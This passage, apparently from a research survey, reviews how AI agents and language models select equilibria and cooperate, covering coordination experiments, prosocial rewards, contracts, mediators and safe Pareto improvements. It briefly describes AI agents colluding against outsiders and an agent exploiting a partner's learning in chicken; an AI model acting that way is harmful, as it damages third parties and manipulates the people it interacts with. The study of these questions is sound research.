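AI can also change a game between two people without being a player. In *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) had 120 pairs play chicken by driving remote-controlled cars towards each other on a single-lane road. A driver could leave the road to avoid a crash but lost three quarters of their speed while off it. In each of ten rounds, a driver's bonus started at $1.50 and shrank until they reached the far end. Drivers who crashed and failed to arrive within 30 seconds earned nothing. Some pairs drove palm-sized robots on a real model landscape and others drove virtual cars. Half could send the messages "Go ahead" and "Thank you" while driving.

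Half of the pairs also had a steering aid in both cars, which swerved at the last moment if the driver did not. Without it, crashes were common, but some pairs learned to take turns giving way:

| Setting, without the steering aid | Rounds with a crash | Rounds spent taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual cars, no messages | 18.7% | 15.3% |
| Real cars, no messages | 11.3% | 4.7% |
| Virtual cars, messages | 22.7% | 17.3% |
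| Real cars, messages | 10.7% | 24.7% |

With the aid, crashes fell sharply and turn-taking disappeared in every setting. Drivers also sent fewer messages and waited longer before giving way. They swerved before the point where the aid would step in 24% of the time when they had it, compared with 61% without it.

The payoffs explain much of this. Let b be the value of driving straight through and c what a driver loses by swerving. In ordinary chicken, two drivers who both hold out get nothing. With the steering aid, both cars swerve at the last moment, and each driver gets roughly b − c, the same as for giving way deliberately. A driver never loses by holding out, and gains c whenever the other gives way first. Taking turns would still be better for both, at b − c/2 a round on average, but someone would have to give way first for no immediate benefit. The steering aid therefore changed the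 payoffs rather than selecting among the equilibria of the original game, and it removed the danger that had made people negotiate.

Drivers still performed better with the aid, and a designer who cares mainly about crashes would be right to install it. The decline in giving way would matter more where people sometimes still have to make room for one another without the aid's help. Drivers who have stopped giving way might be out of practice, although the experiment did not test what happened after the aid was gone.

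People may change their behaviour even when they only suspect that others have help from AI. Atella-Suri and Kube studied this with participants from the University of Bonn, who played two games in groups of four and received €4 plus their earnings. In the main comparison, none of the participants could use AI. Eighty-one knew that nobody else in their group could either, while 80 knew that some of the others might be able to.

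One of the games was a four-player prisoner's dilemma in which each token put into a common pot returned 0.4 to every player. The other was a minimum-effort game. Each player had 20 hours, and each hour of effort cost that player one coin. Everyone was then paid 1.6 coins for each hour worked by whoever worked least. An extra hour was worthwhile only if there was more than a 62.5% chance that the other three would match it.

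| Average, out of 20 | Nobody else can use AI | Others may use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Own effort | 12.6 | 10.4 |
| Effort expected of others | 11.4 | 9.4 |
| Own contribution to the pot | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| Contribution expected of others | 7.8 | 7.3 |

Suspicion lowered both effort and contributions, but apparently for different reasons. In the minimum-effort game, people's own effort fell by about as much as the effort they expected of others. About 85% said they would raise their effort if others did, with or without suspicion. They followed the same rule but expected less of others, which is how equilibrium selection works. In the pot game, people gave about two tokens fewer even though their expectations hardly changed. They also felt less close to group members who might use AI and matched other people's contributions less fully. This looks more like a drop in their willingness to contribute.

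The researchers had predicted the opposite for the minimum-effort game, because they expected people to trust AI-assisted partners to recognise the best equilibrium. Both main differences are only just statistically significant, and everyone played the pot game first, which may have influenced how they played the second game. A larger replication could easily produce different results.

Atella-Suri and Kube cite related studies with mixed findings. Shen and colleagues (2025) gave one of two players a chatbot adviser. Overall cooperation did not change significantly, but the players without an adviser saw their assisted partners as colder and more competitive. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) replaced team members with automated co-workers. This could increase coordination failures and reduce human effort, even when the machine did the job better than the person it replaced.

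Whether people are right to be pessimistic depends on which AI the others consult. Atella-Suri and Kube asked two chatbots for advice on the minimum-effort game 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended no effort in 81 cases and the full 20 hours in only 11, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended 20 hours in 95. If three group members each followed separate advice from Gemini, all three would choose 20 hours about 86% of the time, above the 62.5% needed to make full effort worthwhile for the fourth member. If just one of the three asked ChatGPT instead, the chance would drop to about 10%. A chatbot's default advice could determine which equilibrium a whole group reaches, including members who never use it, but someone who knows only that the others "may use AI" can't tell what advice the others are getting.

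## Training agents to coordinate with partners they have not met

Developers can change how an agent plays by choosing whom it practises with and what it is rewarded for. An agent that practises only with copies of itself learns one of many possible conventions, and often fails with people who follow another. Agents trained with newer methods play fairly well with people in a simple cooking game where both players want the same thing. There is much less evidence from games in which the players' interests conflict.

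### Why practising with copies is not enough

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers, and both win a point if they pull the same one. Suppose an agent learns this game by self-play, with a copy of itself as its partner. At first the two copies pull levers at random, but eventually they both pull the seventh lever, for example, and the reward makes both more likely to pull it again. By the end of training they match every time. Another agent trained the same way from a different random start may settle on the third lever, and these two agents would never match if they played together.

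More self-play does not prepare an agent for partners it has not met. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that once two copies of an agent have found an equilibrium, neither has a reason to explore other equilibria. This does no harm in chess or Go, where one player's loss is the other's gain, so an opponent's unexpected mistake only helps the agent. But when two players share a goal, an unexpected move by one can hurt both.

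In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that self-play agents coordinated poorly with people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks fill pots with onions and serve the soup, and both get the same reward for each dish. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents usually played as if everyone would go round in one particular direction, and they kept colliding with people who went the other way until those people gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, the agent used only one, and stood waiting for soup from it while the person filled the other.

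The problem is worse in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Hu and colleagues found that self-play agents averaged 24.0 out of 25 with copies of themselves but only 2.5 with separately trained agents. In one pair, a hint that meant "discard the first card" to one agent meant "play the second card" to the other.

### Older remedies and what they assume

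Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, trained a program to imitate those people, and then trained an agent to work well with the imitator. Sixty people each played with one type of agent. In three kitchens, the agent trained with the imitator scored higher than the agents trained without human data. In the other two, it scored about as well as the best of them.

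This method assumes that future partners will stick to the conventions in the recordings, but people adapt. They learned to work around the inflexible self-play agents, which probably explains why the new agent's advantage was smaller with people than in simulation.

Other-play, the method Hu and colleagues proposed, needs no human data. It randomly relabels interchangeable options in each practice game. One player's seventh lever may then be the other's third, so a habit of pulling "the seventh lever" does not help them coordinate.

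Now suppose one of the ten levers is worth 0.9 points instead of 1. Relabelling can swap the other nine levers with each other but not with the 0.9-point lever. Two agents that each pick one of the nine at random match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. If both pull the 0.9-point lever, they always match and get 0.9. Other-play agents therefore learn to pull the lever worth the least, as Schelling's parachutists went to the only house on the map instead of one of many crossroads.

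The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable in the same way. Other-play raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.5 to 15.3, and adding an extra training task raised it to 22.1. Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with each of two agents, averaging 15.8 points with an other-play agent and 9.2 with a self-play agent. The same self-play agent had averaged 21.0 with separately trained agents of its own kind, so an agent that does well with unfamiliar machines may still do badly with people.

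Other-play assumes that the players share no conventions and know only which options are interchangeable. It is the best rule if the partner follows it too. But people do have conventions. If 60% of people would pull the first lever and 20% the odd one, an agent would average 0.6 points by pulling the first lever and 0.18 by pulling the odd one. Similarly, an agent that treats left and right as interchangeable has no reason to drive on the left in Britain. The method also adds nothing if the game has no known symmetries, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*.

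Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, instead trained an agent to cope with many conventions. They trained 32 self-play agents from different random starts and saved each one at the beginning, middle and end of its training. They then froze these 96 partners and trained a new agent to do well with all of them, so only the new agent could adapt. In a study with 114 people, it served more dishes than the other agents tested, and people preferred it.

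Some of that success had little to do with conventions and evidently came from practice with unskilled partners. The agent's deliveries with a model imitating a human player fell from 10.6 to 4.7 when its training left out the untrained and half-trained partners.

Training with varied partners assumes that at least some of them behave enough like the person the agent will meet. Some evidence supports using varied partners, since the 25 users in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) did not all follow the same convention. The method also assumes that the reward covers everything people want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes someone who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. An agent trained with Strouse's method added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless.

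The last of these remedies keeps an agent close to human play while it improves. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applies this remedy to Diplomacy, a seven-player board game about conquering Europe in which players need allies although only one can win outright. In the no-press version, players cannot send messages. The agent maximises its expected payoff minus a penalty, λ × D, where D measures how far its policy is from a model of human play and λ sets the size of the penalty.

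A small example shows how the penalty selects an equilibrium. Suppose there are two conventions, and each player gets 1 point if both follow the same one. The model of human play follows the first convention 90% of the time. If both players have this penalty and λ is above about 0.18, the only stable outcome is for both to follow the first convention nearly all the time. With a smaller λ, they can also settle on the convention that people rarely use.

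In 200 games with 62 people, the two agents with this penalty averaged 27% and 26% of the points, compared with an equal share of 14%. One of them ranked first among the 43 players with at least five games. An agent that had learned by self-play from scratch averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. Starting from human play was not enough without the penalty, because the agent drifted away from human habits as it trained.

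This method assumes that human conventions are worth keeping. It makes an agent easier to work with, but if people in a stag hunt are stuck hunting hare, it makes the agent more likely to hunt hare too.

### Recent results with people

Carroll and colleagues had suggested that self-play might work better if an agent had to cope with many kitchens. Jha and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ kitchens. Their agents practised only with copies of themselves, but they scored higher with people than agents trained with varied partners in a single kitchen did. People also rated them above all the other agents. Training across kitchens should favour habits that work widely over habits that help only in particular kitchens, such as always going clockwise.

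Varying the kitchens does not remove arbitrary conventions, though. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, used a game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. Self-play agents trained on many layouts coped with new layouts but did worse with new partners. When both the layout and the partner were new, the self-play agents scored about half as much as an agent trained with varied partners on varied layouts.

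Zhang's agent also learns to predict what will happen next in the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner. Seventy-three people played a short game of Overcooked with each of six agents. They scored highest with Zhang's in both kitchens tested, and rated it the most adaptable. The agent in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) works out its partner's strategy during play. In a study with 119 participants, teams scored higher with this agent than with either of the two it was compared against. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) created variety in training by blocking some of the situations an agent could reach. They also report good results with people in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*.

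It is unclear how much of this progress comes from choosing the right equilibrium. *OvercookedV2* (2025) argues that agents often fail in Overcooked because a partner with slightly different timing leads them into situations they never encountered in training. If so, a better score may only mean that the agent handles unfamiliar situations better. In Hanabi, where conventions matter more, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) still describes coordination with people as an open problem.

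Team scores can also hide which side is adapting. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports an Overcooked study in which people gradually took over more of the deliveries from their AI partner while the team's score stayed the same. *NestRL* (2026) tries to prepare agents for such changes by training them with partners that adapt.

### Rewarding an agent for its partner's payoff

These methods help an agent find a convention that its partner also follows, but none is designed to move a pair from a safe equilibrium to a better one. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) addresses that problem by changing what the agent maximises. A *prosocial* agent maximises (1 − α) × its own payoff + α × its partner's payoff. An α of 0 makes the agent selfish, and an α of 1/2 weights both payoffs equally.

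In one version of the stag hunt, two players get 4 each if both hunt stag and 2 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the one hunting hare gets 3 and the one hunting stag gets nothing. An agent playing this game thinks its partner will hunt stag with probability p.

- Stag is worth 4p + 3α(1 − p) to the agent. If the partner hunts hare, the agent gets nothing itself but still values the partner's 3.
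- Hare is worth 3(1 − α)p + 2(1 − p). If the partner hunts stag, the agent gets 3 and the partner gets nothing.

Hunting stag is better when 3p + 3α − 2 is above zero, so p, the agent's belief that its partner will hunt stag, must exceed 2/3 − α. A selfish agent (α = 0) must be more than two-thirds sure that its partner will hunt stag. The threshold falls to one half when α is 1/6 and to one sixth when α is 1/2. When α is above 2/3, the agent hunts stag whatever it expects its partner to do.

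The partner's threshold is still 2/3, but the partner learns from what the agent does. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's model, each player makes the best reply to its current belief and then adjusts the belief towards what it has just seen. If both begin above their thresholds, they end up at stag, and if both begin below, they end up at hare. Otherwise the result depends on how fast each of them learns. If every starting belief from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the chances are:

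| | Certain to reach stag | Certain to reach hare | Depends on learning speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 11% | 44% | 44% |
| One has an α of 1/2 | 28% | 11% | 61% |
| Both have an α of 1/2 | 69% | 3% | 28% |

Changing one agent therefore removes most of the starting points that lead inevitably to hare. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that in any two-player game of this kind, if either player's α is high enough, learning can only lead to stag. Raising α can be worthwhile even for a developer who cares only about their own agent, because that agent ends up with 4 instead of 2.

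In one set of simulations of a two-player stag hunt, making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial. In groups of five, a single prosocial agent helped a great deal when it was at the center of a star network, but had little influence when every agent played with every other. In a game that depended on the weakest member's effort, the group coordinated poorly even when all five agents were prosocial.

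The effect of having one prosocial agent also depended on the game. It helped in a game where players could pick young plants for themselves or wait for ripe ones that rewarded both, because a partner could easily discover that waiting was worthwhile. It helped little in a game where a stag chased the nearest player, because that player usually met the stag alone while exploring and learned to avoid it.

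A prosocial agent is also easy to exploit in a prisoner's dilemma. With the prison sentences used in the first section, an agent with an α above 1/3 stays silent whatever it expects its partner to do. A selfish partner then confesses and goes free, while the agent serves three years. A developer who doesn't know which game an agent will face therefore can't treat a high α as a safe default.

### Shaping how a partner learns

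An agent can also lead a partner to play stag for purely selfish reasons, if it accounts for the partner's learning. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe work by Jakob Foerster and colleagues (2017), who built a model of the partner's learning into the agent's own objective. This approach worked in simple social dilemmas.

In the stag hunt above, such an agent would weigh a loss in the early rounds against a gain in later ones. Suppose the partner uses the agent's past choices to estimate the chance that it will hunt stag, starting as if it had seen the agent hunt stag once and hare once. The partner's first estimate is 1/2, so it hunts hare. If the agent keeps hunting stag, the estimate rises to 2/3 after one round and 3/4 after two, and the partner hunts stag from the third round on. The agent gives up 2 points in each of the first two rounds and gains 2 in every later round, so it breaks even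 after four rounds.

If the partner has already seen ten more rounds of hare, the agent must hunt stag alone for 22 rounds and breaks even only after 44. The agent loses much less by leading a partner who has not yet formed a habit.

An agent can also use the same foresight to benefit at its partner's expense. In chicken, an agent that keeps going until its partner learns to yield gets 3, while the partner gets 1. Carroll's self-play agents accidentally taught people to yield in this way because the agents never changed course.

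### Does post-training change which equilibrium a language model chooses?

*Post-training* is the stage at which developers turn a model that predicts text into an assistant with a particular character. It can change which convention a model follows. For example, the models in the first section had learned different national rules for emergency vehicles.

It is harder to tell whether training for helpfulness or good character leads a model to choose stag instead of hare. Affonso found large differences in cooperation between successive models, but those models differ in much more than post-training, and some of the games were prisoner's dilemmas, not stag hunts. A proper test would compare the same model before and after post-training, in unfamiliar stag hunts with a range of belief thresholds.

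The formula for prosocial agents suggests that how readily a model cooperates depends on whom it learns to help. An assistant that values its user's payoff as much as its own would hunt stag with that user even with little confidence that the user would do the same. But if two assistants negotiate for different companies and each cares only about its own client, the threshold between them is still 2/3, however helpful they are to their clients. An assistant that cared about everyone affected would have a lower threshold, but its client could lose out in a prisoner's dilemma.

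Current assistants do not reliably adopt conventions from the people they work with, either. In the first experiment in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs of people describing things to each other soon switched to short analogies, while pairs of AI models kept writing long geometric descriptions. In mixed pairs, the person often proposed a convention that the AI did not adopt.

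Results from game-playing agents give some reason to doubt that cooperative habits carry over to new games automatically. Agents trained with varied partners in one setting failed when the layout changed, and agents trained on varied layouts did worse with new partners. If language models are similar, a model that learned to cooperate in conversation might not do so when bidding for a contract. But language models learn from far more varied material, so the comparison is only suggestive.

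### Can agents learn to cooperate in a world that does not respond?

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that the usual way of building AI cannot be relied on to produce cooperation, however capable the systems become. Developers train models on fixed text, improve them against fixed measures of human approval, and test them on fixed benchmarks. But people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to a model's behavior, so it ends up in conditions it was not trained for.

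In the street-crossing example, suppose a developer trains a car on records of pedestrians who step out one time in twelve. A car that always yields gets an average payoff of about 1.92 against them, as good as any other policy. Once pedestrians learn that it always yields, they always cross, and the car's payoff falls to 1.

Trivedi and colleagues also give a formal version. Changing an agent's policy affects its performance both directly and through the way others respond. If those responses hurt the agent enough, a change that improves its score in training makes it do worse after release. They call such optimisation *self-undermining*. Even an AI that does exactly what its developer intended could move a society from a good equilibrium to a bad one.

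Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a more capable AI could predict how everyone would respond, because there are no data on how people react to a system that has never existed, and people may react to the predictions themselves. They add that even a correct prediction would not make it legitimate for an AI to choose an outcome for people who had no say in it. In their view, cooperation is the process by which a society selects good equilibria, so an AI has to take part in it with others.

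The cooking experiments are the best evidence that fixed training can produce agents that coordinate with partners who adapt. Strouse's agent trained with frozen partners and Jha's trained only with copies of itself, but both worked well with people they had never met. Trivedi and colleagues cite Jha's paper as a step towards agents that coordinate with people, and Natasha Jaques is an author of both papers.

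The formal argument also assumes that other players' responses hurt the agent. In a stag hunt, those responses can help, since a partner who learns that an agent always hunts stag will join it. The danger is therefore greatest when the players' interests conflict, as in chicken.

Trivedi and colleagues answer that behaving cooperatively in training is different from cooperating after release, when others can look for weaknesses in the policy. The cooking experiments do not settle this, because both players get the same reward, so neither can gain by exploiting the other. Diplomacy is a harder test, and an agent anchored to a fixed record of human play did very well at it. But the agent's score measured how much it won, not whether the group reached a good outcome. The human players also didn't know which opponent was the AI, so they had little chance to adapt to it specifically.

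Trivedi and colleagues want developers to test AI systems with partners who adapt their behaviour to the system. Most of the cooking studies gave people only a few minutes with each agent, which is long enough to learn to move out of its way but not to learn how they could take advantage of it.

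## Contracts, mediators and agreements among developers

A developer who can't change how other companies' agents behave may still be able to change the rules under which the agents interact. In tests with language models, enforceable contracts and trusted mediators produced a good deal of cooperation even though each model was told to maximise its own score. But somebody has to choose the contract, and companies may disagree about its terms even if they all want one.

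### Four mechanisms compared

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models from 2024 and 2025, one of them with and without reasoning. The models played four *social dilemmas*, games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off than joint cooperation. These were a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player game with a shared pot, a game where two sellers undercut each other's prices, and a game where an investor must trust a business to share its returns. The newer models nearly always defected, while GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

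Tewolde and colleagues then added one mechanism at a time. With repetition, players kept the same partner and had an 80% chance of playing another round. With reputation, they got a new partner each round and saw a record of that partner's recent play. A longer version of the record also showed what the partner's earlier partners had done. With mediation, a player could let a mediator choose its move, following a published plan that depended on which other players had also delegated. With contracts, players could agree on payments to each other that depended on their moves.

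The table gives average scores, where 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 is the result if everyone cooperates fully. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that scored best.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After users switched |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, short record | 0.32 | not calculated |
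| Reputation, longer record | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediators did best among mixed models, although the gap between the two is hardly larger than the margins of error. Repetition worked much better in pairs than in groups, recovering about 77% of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma but only a third in the three-player pot game.

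### Which equilibria each mechanism leaves

The prisoner's dilemma in these tests had the following payoffs:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose both players accept a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator 2 points. The game becomes:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
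| Defect | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

A player now gets 2 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever the other player does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Any payment above 1 point would have the same effect.

The contract takes effect only if both players accept it, so it is also an equilibrium for both to reject it and then defect. But this bad equilibrium is easy to escape. A player who accepts loses nothing if the other rejects and gains a point if the other accepts, so even a tiny chance that the other will accept gives a player reason to accept.

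A mediator has a similar effect. Suppose it cooperates on behalf of both players if both delegate to it, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, a player gets 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting; otherwise, both choices yield the same payoff. So neither player needs to trust the other before delegating, although both defecting is still an equilibrium.

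Repetition still requires some trust, because it turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. With these payoffs and an 80% chance of another round, grim trigger is better than constant defection only for a player who thinks the other is more than 25% likely to be using grim trigger too. Repetition also leaves many other equilibria, so the players still need a focal point or a shared history to settle on one.

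Reputation works only if players trust strangers and how those strangers will interpret their record. A player punishes a defector by defecting, and a short record doesn't show the reason. The longer record shows it, and Tewolde and colleagues use that record to prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium, but the models did slightly worse with it. The models also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record, which gives a model facing them little reason to build a good reputation.

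The ranking was almost reversed in a stag hunt, where the best outcome was worth 5 points. The models averaged 3.7 points without any mechanism, 4.3 with contracts, 4.7 with mediation, 4.8 with repetition and at least 4.9 with either kind of record. In a stag hunt, cooperating is worthwhile even without a payment if the other player also cooperates, so a player only needs a reason to expect that, and a record of past play provides one. This fits McAdams's distinction between cooperation and coordination problems.

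The experimenters' software enforced every contract at no cost. Deployed agents would need a court, a payment system or trusted software to enforce theirs. Their contracts might also leave outsiders worse off. Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents that cooperate with each other may be colluding against everyone else.

### Choosing among contracts

The contract above gives each player 2 points. If it also required the second player to transfer half a point to the first, the first would get 2.5 and the second 1.5. Both would still prefer that to mutual defection, but the second player would rather have the half point go the other way. If each holds out for a contract that favours them, they may fail to agree on one.

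In *CoopEval*, each model proposed a contract or mediator, then all the models voted, with ties broken at random. Tewolde and colleagues note that without a vote, players choosing among all the proposals would face a severe coordination problem. The vote therefore selected the equilibrium, and the experimenters had supplied the voting rule. Companies whose agents meet in a market would first have to agree on one.

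The winning contracts did not always share the gains evenly. The models averaged 0.80 overall, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, while Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated.

### Two companies with different ideas of fairness

When companies delegate decisions to AI agents, each company's choice of agent is a move in a game. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) studies such games. Even if every agent does exactly what its company wants, the companies may have chosen agents that work poorly together.

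*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a lopsided Battle of the Sexes. Suppose the agents of companies A and B must send a joint shipment by road or rail, and neither company earns anything if the agents choose differently.

| | B's agent: road | B's agent: rail |
|---|---|---|
| A's agent: road | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A's agent: rail | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

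Both companies want a fair agent, but fairness can mean several things. Maximising the total payoff means choosing road, which is worth 5 in all compared with 4 for rail. Maximising the payoff of whoever is worse off means choosing rail, where the lower payoff is 2 instead of 1. Maximising the product of the two payoffs, a rule that goes back to John Nash, means tossing a coin that both agents can see, which gives A an average of 3 and B an average of 1.5. All three rules are impartial, because swapping the companies' names would not change the result of any of them.

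If A's agent maximises the total and B's agent helps whoever is worse off, A's agent chooses road and B's chooses rail, so both companies get nothing. The same happens if each company adopts the rule that favours the other. Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement*. Choosing between the two rules gives the companies the same payoff matrix as choosing between road and rail, so the selection problem moves from the agents to their developers without being solved.

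Fairness rules exclude some outcomes. If one equilibrium gives two players 15 and 10 and another gives them 1 and 11, every impartial rule excludes the second. The rules also lead to the same solution when the game is symmetric. If one outcome gives the players 3 and 2 and the other gives them 2 and 3, every impartial rule allows a fair coin toss between them. But the rules can lead to different solutions when the players' positions differ, as they usually do between a buyer and a seller or a large company and a small one.

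In experiments with small learning agents, Stastny and colleagues found that separately trained agents usually cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate. In the lopsided Battle of the Sexes, they did somewhat worse with partners trained on the same fairness rule and much worse with partners trained on a different one. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, some agents punished partners for following a different fairness rule, as if they were cheating. These agents could not talk, so the results don't show whether language models would reach a compromise through discussion.

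### Agents that accept more than one rule

One remedy is to build agents that can switch rules. Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a set of acceptable fairness rules and had it pick a new one at random whenever its partner seemed to be following a different rule. Coordination then failed only if the two sets had no rule in common.

But a flexible agent is easy to exploit. Suppose each company can build an agent that insists on the rule the company prefers or one that accepts either rule. If both agents are flexible, they are equally likely to settle on road or rail. Ignoring the few rounds they lose while they search, the average payoffs per round are:

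| | B accepts either rule | B insists on rail |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts either rule | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| A insists on road | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of chicken. A company that commits first and makes sure the other knows gets its preferred outcome. If both commit before seeing what the other has done, they get nothing.

### Agreements between developers

Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, considers this problem for very powerful systems, whose failure to agree could lead to war. Torges argues that greater intelligence would not solve it. Any method for choosing a fairness rule will also favour one side, so the agents would have to bargain over the method, then over how to choose the method, with "incompatibility problems all the way down". Even agents that share a fairness rule may fail to agree, because one may believe its threat is credible while the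 other thinks it is a bluff.

Torges thinks today's developers are in a better position to agree than their future systems, because they know less about who would benefit. In the shipping example, suppose each company thinks its agent is equally likely to be in A's position or B's. A shared rule of maximising the total is then worth 2.5 to each company, and a shared rule of helping whoever is worse off is worth 2, so both prefer to maximise the total. A company that already knows which position its agent will occupy doesn't have this reason to agree, so the argument is strongest for standards that companies set early.

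Developers could agree on compatible training environments and rewards, or build a single system together. Either way, they would have to divide the benefits, for example by deciding whose goals the joint system serves. Once they agreed on a standard, companies would mostly follow it without outside enforcement, because a company that abandoned it would lose the benefits of coordination. A common data format would let two agents exchange offers, but the agents would also need to agree on which offers are acceptable.

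If one developer is clearly ahead, it can choose a standard, and the others will do best to follow it. In a close race, developers may each commit to a standard before seeing what the others chose. Developers that repeatedly release new versions can learn from failures, but each also has a reason to hold out for a better deal in the next round.

Developers might also make their systems compatible without planning to, for instance by all buying the same bargaining software. Torges cautions that even identical training procedures can produce incompatible rules because of random differences at the start of training, as happened with the self-play agents in the previous section.

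### Improvements that don't require predicting the outcome

Companies may fail to reach an agreement because each expects to win without one. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives the example of two players in a game of chicken who each expect the other to swerve, so both would see taking turns as a loss.

A *safe Pareto improvement* avoids this disagreement. It is a change in the instructions people give their representatives that leaves none of those people worse off, however the representatives would have played under the usual instructions. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) defines it as follows. If the representatives reach outcome Π(G) in the original game G and Π(G′) under the new instructions, then each player's payoff from Π(G′) must be at least as high as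 from Π(G), with certainty.

In their example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a representative, who can demand the desert or hold back, and can send an army or only a political leader. Sending the army is always better for a country acting alone, so under ordinary instructions both representatives send one, and war follows if both demand the desert.

The countries can instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home, but to treat a clash between the two leaders as though it were as bad as war. Each country's instruction applies only if the other gives the same one. The representatives then face the same choice as before, with the same payoffs to consider, but the countries' real payoffs are different:

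| What the representatives do | Ordinary instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The new instructions make it harmless to miss an equilibrium, though they don't select one. In the mixed equilibrium, where each representative demands the desert one time in four, the instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to know these odds, because they do at least as well as before in every row.

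The same idea can help a lawmaker compare two sets of rules. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) shows that we can sometimes prove that one game will turn out better than another without predicting how people will play either.

The guarantee assumes that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other representative does. It also assumes that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. Experiments on focal points suggest that names may matter. If "send the leader" stands out differently from "send the army", the representatives may reach a different row of the table, and one country could end up worse off.

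### Deflecting threats

A *surrogate goal* applies this idea to threats. Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob's AI agent gives up a market. Bob can make the agent care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing.

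*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested, in 101 scenarios, whether language models could respond to a threat to burn money as they would to an ordinary threat. Fine-tuning, tried on GPT-3.5, and a three-step procedure both worked much better than explaining the idea in a prompt. In the three-step procedure, a model detects a threat to burn money, translates it into an ordinary threat, and responds to the translation. Each step has a separate context, so the last one contains no sign that the original threat was harmless. This procedure also had the fewest side effects on other tasks.

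The weak results from prompting suggest that language models don't automatically play equivalent games alike, but that developers can train or structure them to do so. The experiment tested only the agent under threat. Bob benefits only if Alice also believes that the agent cares about burned money and is willing to switch threats. Since the agent cares equally about both kinds of threat, Alice has no reason to switch unless Bob also makes the agent slightly less likely to give in to ordinary threats.

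### Paying for a safer game

In the desert example, the countries could use options that their representatives would never have chosen alone. The ordinary game of chicken has no such options, but Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that payments can take their place. In their version, each player gets 3 if both swerve and −9 if neither does. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5.

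Instead of driving, each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. If both write "dare", they both swerve and each pays 12 to an outsider, which leaves them at −9, the same as in a crash. They have the same reasons for caution as before, but someone else now receives what they lose. They sell the right to this payment in advance and share the proceeds. In the mixed equilibrium, both dare one time in 36, so the right to the combined 24 points is worth 24/36, or two thirds of a point. If a buyer pays that much, each player's average rises from about 2.67 to 3.

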